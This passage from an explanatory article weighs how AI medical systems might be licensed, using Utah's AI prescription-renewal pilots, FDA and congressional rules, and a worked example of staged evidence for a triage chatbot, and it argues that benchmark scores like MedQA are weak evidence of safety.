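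It is also unclear whom a board would discipline. In their editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called the proposal a clever thought experiment, but saw difficulties in defining the responsible party and finding regulators with enough expertise. Unlike a doctor, a model has no career to lose, so the penalty has to fall on a company or a clinician. Under the proposal, the supervising clinician and hospital would be liable for higher-risk functions, and developers would become liable as the system gained independence. When three different firms supply the model, the prompts and the connection to the hospital's records, there is still a dispute to settle over who is liable.

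A vendor can also replace a model overnight after it passes, and a yearly review might not catch any damage for months. A stricter rule would tie the licence to one version and require new tests after every significant change. Old benchmarks would be useful here because they are cheap to repeat. If a model scored 96% on MedQA's 1,273 test questions before an update, a fall of more than about 1.5 points would be unlikely to come from sampling error alone. A steady score would be weaker evidence that the update did no harm, since the model could get worse at questioning patients without any change in its exam answers.

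Some state politicians favour a looser kind of licence. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a pro-AI think tank, would license "informational" and "autonomous" services separately and sort medical conditions by risk. A new board would oversee the services but would need a two-thirds vote to restrict what AI may do or limit market entry. Just over a third of its members could therefore block a restriction even after evidence of harm. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced licensing bills, many of them modelled on Cicero's.

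### What federal rules ask for

No federal rule allows an AI system to practise medicine on the basis of an exam score. For software that counts as a device, the FDA considers whether the product works for its intended use. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that advises health professionals if they can review the basis for its advice themselves. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly.

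In practice, the FDA has left much of this field alone. An FDA spokesperson told Perrone in July 2026 that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. The agency has also indicated that it will take a hands-off approach under the current administration.

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA approves, clears or authorises it. The bill was still in a House committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Neither condition includes an exam score, so the FDA and the states would still choose what evidence to require.

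### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI do work that the law reserves for clinicians. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with up to two extensions, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. Doctronic, the first company to use this arrangement for prescriptions, renews clinicians' existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. It can't change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance.

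Doctronic's main evidence was a company study of 500 urgent-care video visits, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study is closer to practice than an exam is, but it tested diagnosis of new complaints, while the AI in the pilot renews existing prescriptions. For a renewal, the AI has to find out whether the drug still works, whether the patient has new side effects and whether another medicine interacts with it.

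To make up for this gap, the agreement required a doctor to check the first 250 patients' prescriptions before they reached a pharmacy. The state later tightened the rule to 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs. Seven months into the pilot, doctors were still checking every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved the renewal 97% of the time.

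The 97% figure favors the AI, because a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an approval but never the reverse. But 91% may be too low, since doctors also disagree with one another. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* handles this sensibly by having companies publish both how often reviewers disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other.

Other pilots have numerical thresholds. Legion Health's system, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, needs doctors to agree with it on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. These samples are large enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. A system that makes a dangerous error in 1.2% of cases, or about one in 84, still has about a 5% chance of making none in 250 (0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect record on the first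 250 requests can't rule out that error rate.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah added three more pilots in October 2026, including one in which Nolla Health's AI can issue a patient's first acne prescription. Two doctors must approve every prescription at first. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI can move to weekly checks of prescriptions already issued only if it has at least 95% agreement and has never missed a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing, such as pregnancy.

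None of this relies on an exam score. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* lists testing before deployment as acceptable evidence, along with published research, similar products and FDA clearance, so a company could probably submit a score. But the thresholds for giving an AI more independence are based on its decisions about real patients.

Critics object mostly to the order of events. Bressman told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch instead of accepting the company's word. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for suspending the pilot. Its chair, Alan Smith, pointed out that the drug list included blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The state has since set up a working group with the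 board and removed two drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In late November 2026, the office's FAQ still listed the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026, with no mention of an extension.

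### An example: telling patients where to go

Suppose a company wants approval for a chatbot that tells patients whether to look after themselves, book an appointment or go to an emergency department, and the application includes a MedQA score of 96%. A typical user might be the man with painful urination, who needs a test within a few days. If he also had a high fever and pain in his side, the infection might have reached a kidney and he should see someone the same day. The chatbot has to ask about those symptoms and recommend a level of care rather than name a cause.

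A reviewer could ask for the following evidence, stage by stage.

| Stage | Evidence the reviewer needs | What the MedQA score adds |
|---|---|---|
| First screening | Basic medical knowledge, and a record of which model and prompts the company tested | A reason to continue, or to stop if the score is low |
| Written cases | Missed emergencies and false alarms across many conditions, with the chatbot free to ask questions and answer in its own words | Little, since MedQA doesn't test choice of care |
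| Trial with the public | Whether users choose the right care more often than people using a search engine | Almost nothing |
| Supervised use | Clinicians check the advice before patients act on it, and the company compares disagreements with those between clinicians | Almost nothing |
| Limited release | Delayed treatment, hospital admissions, deaths and unnecessary visits, broken down by age and language | Nothing |
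| Renewal or update | The earlier tests again on the new version, plus complaints and incidents | A warning if the score drops |

The reviewer should count missed emergencies and false alarms separately, because a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency. The written cases also need to include about 300 emergencies. By the same calculation as for Legion Health, the chatbot would have to handle that many without a miss before the reviewer could be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 1%. Collecting 300 emergencies from ordinary users would take about 15,000 users if 2% of them have one, and some might come to harm. The emergencies should cover different conditions rather than repeat the same asthma attack, since a model can handle one condition badly and the others well.

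Good results on the written cases wouldn't justify skipping the trial with the public, because users may leave out symptoms or misunderstand the advice. If supervising clinicians correct the chatbot's mistakes before patients see them, the results measure how safe the chatbot and clinicians are together. The reviewer would also need the uncorrected advice to judge the chatbot alone.

### When a low score is enough to say no

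A high MedQA score does little to separate safe chatbots from unsafe ones, but a low score can still rule one out. Suppose 100 companies apply and 30 of their chatbots are safe. Of the safe ones, 29 score above 85% on MedQA, and so do 50 of the 70 unsafe ones. These numbers are invented, but they give

chance that a high scorer is safe = 29 / 79 ≈ 37%

chance that a low scorer is safe = 1 / 21 ≈ 5%

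A high score barely improves on the reviewer's initial 30%. But a low score is a good reason to reject the application before anyone spends money on a trial or exposes patients to the chatbot. A system that gives general medical advice needs broad knowledge, and if it fails questions that provide all the facts and four possible answers, it is unlikely to do better with a vague message from a worried patient.

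A low score can reflect how a model formats its answers, so the reviewer should read some of the wrong answers before counting the score against it. Command R+ came last on the Vals AI leaderboard, apparently in large part because of its formatting, yet it was good at naming relevant conditions when working alone in the Oxford trial. A low score also matters less for a narrow product. An acne tool that can prescribe only a few creams doesn't need to know how to treat a stroke, as long as it reliably stops when a patient has something other than acne.
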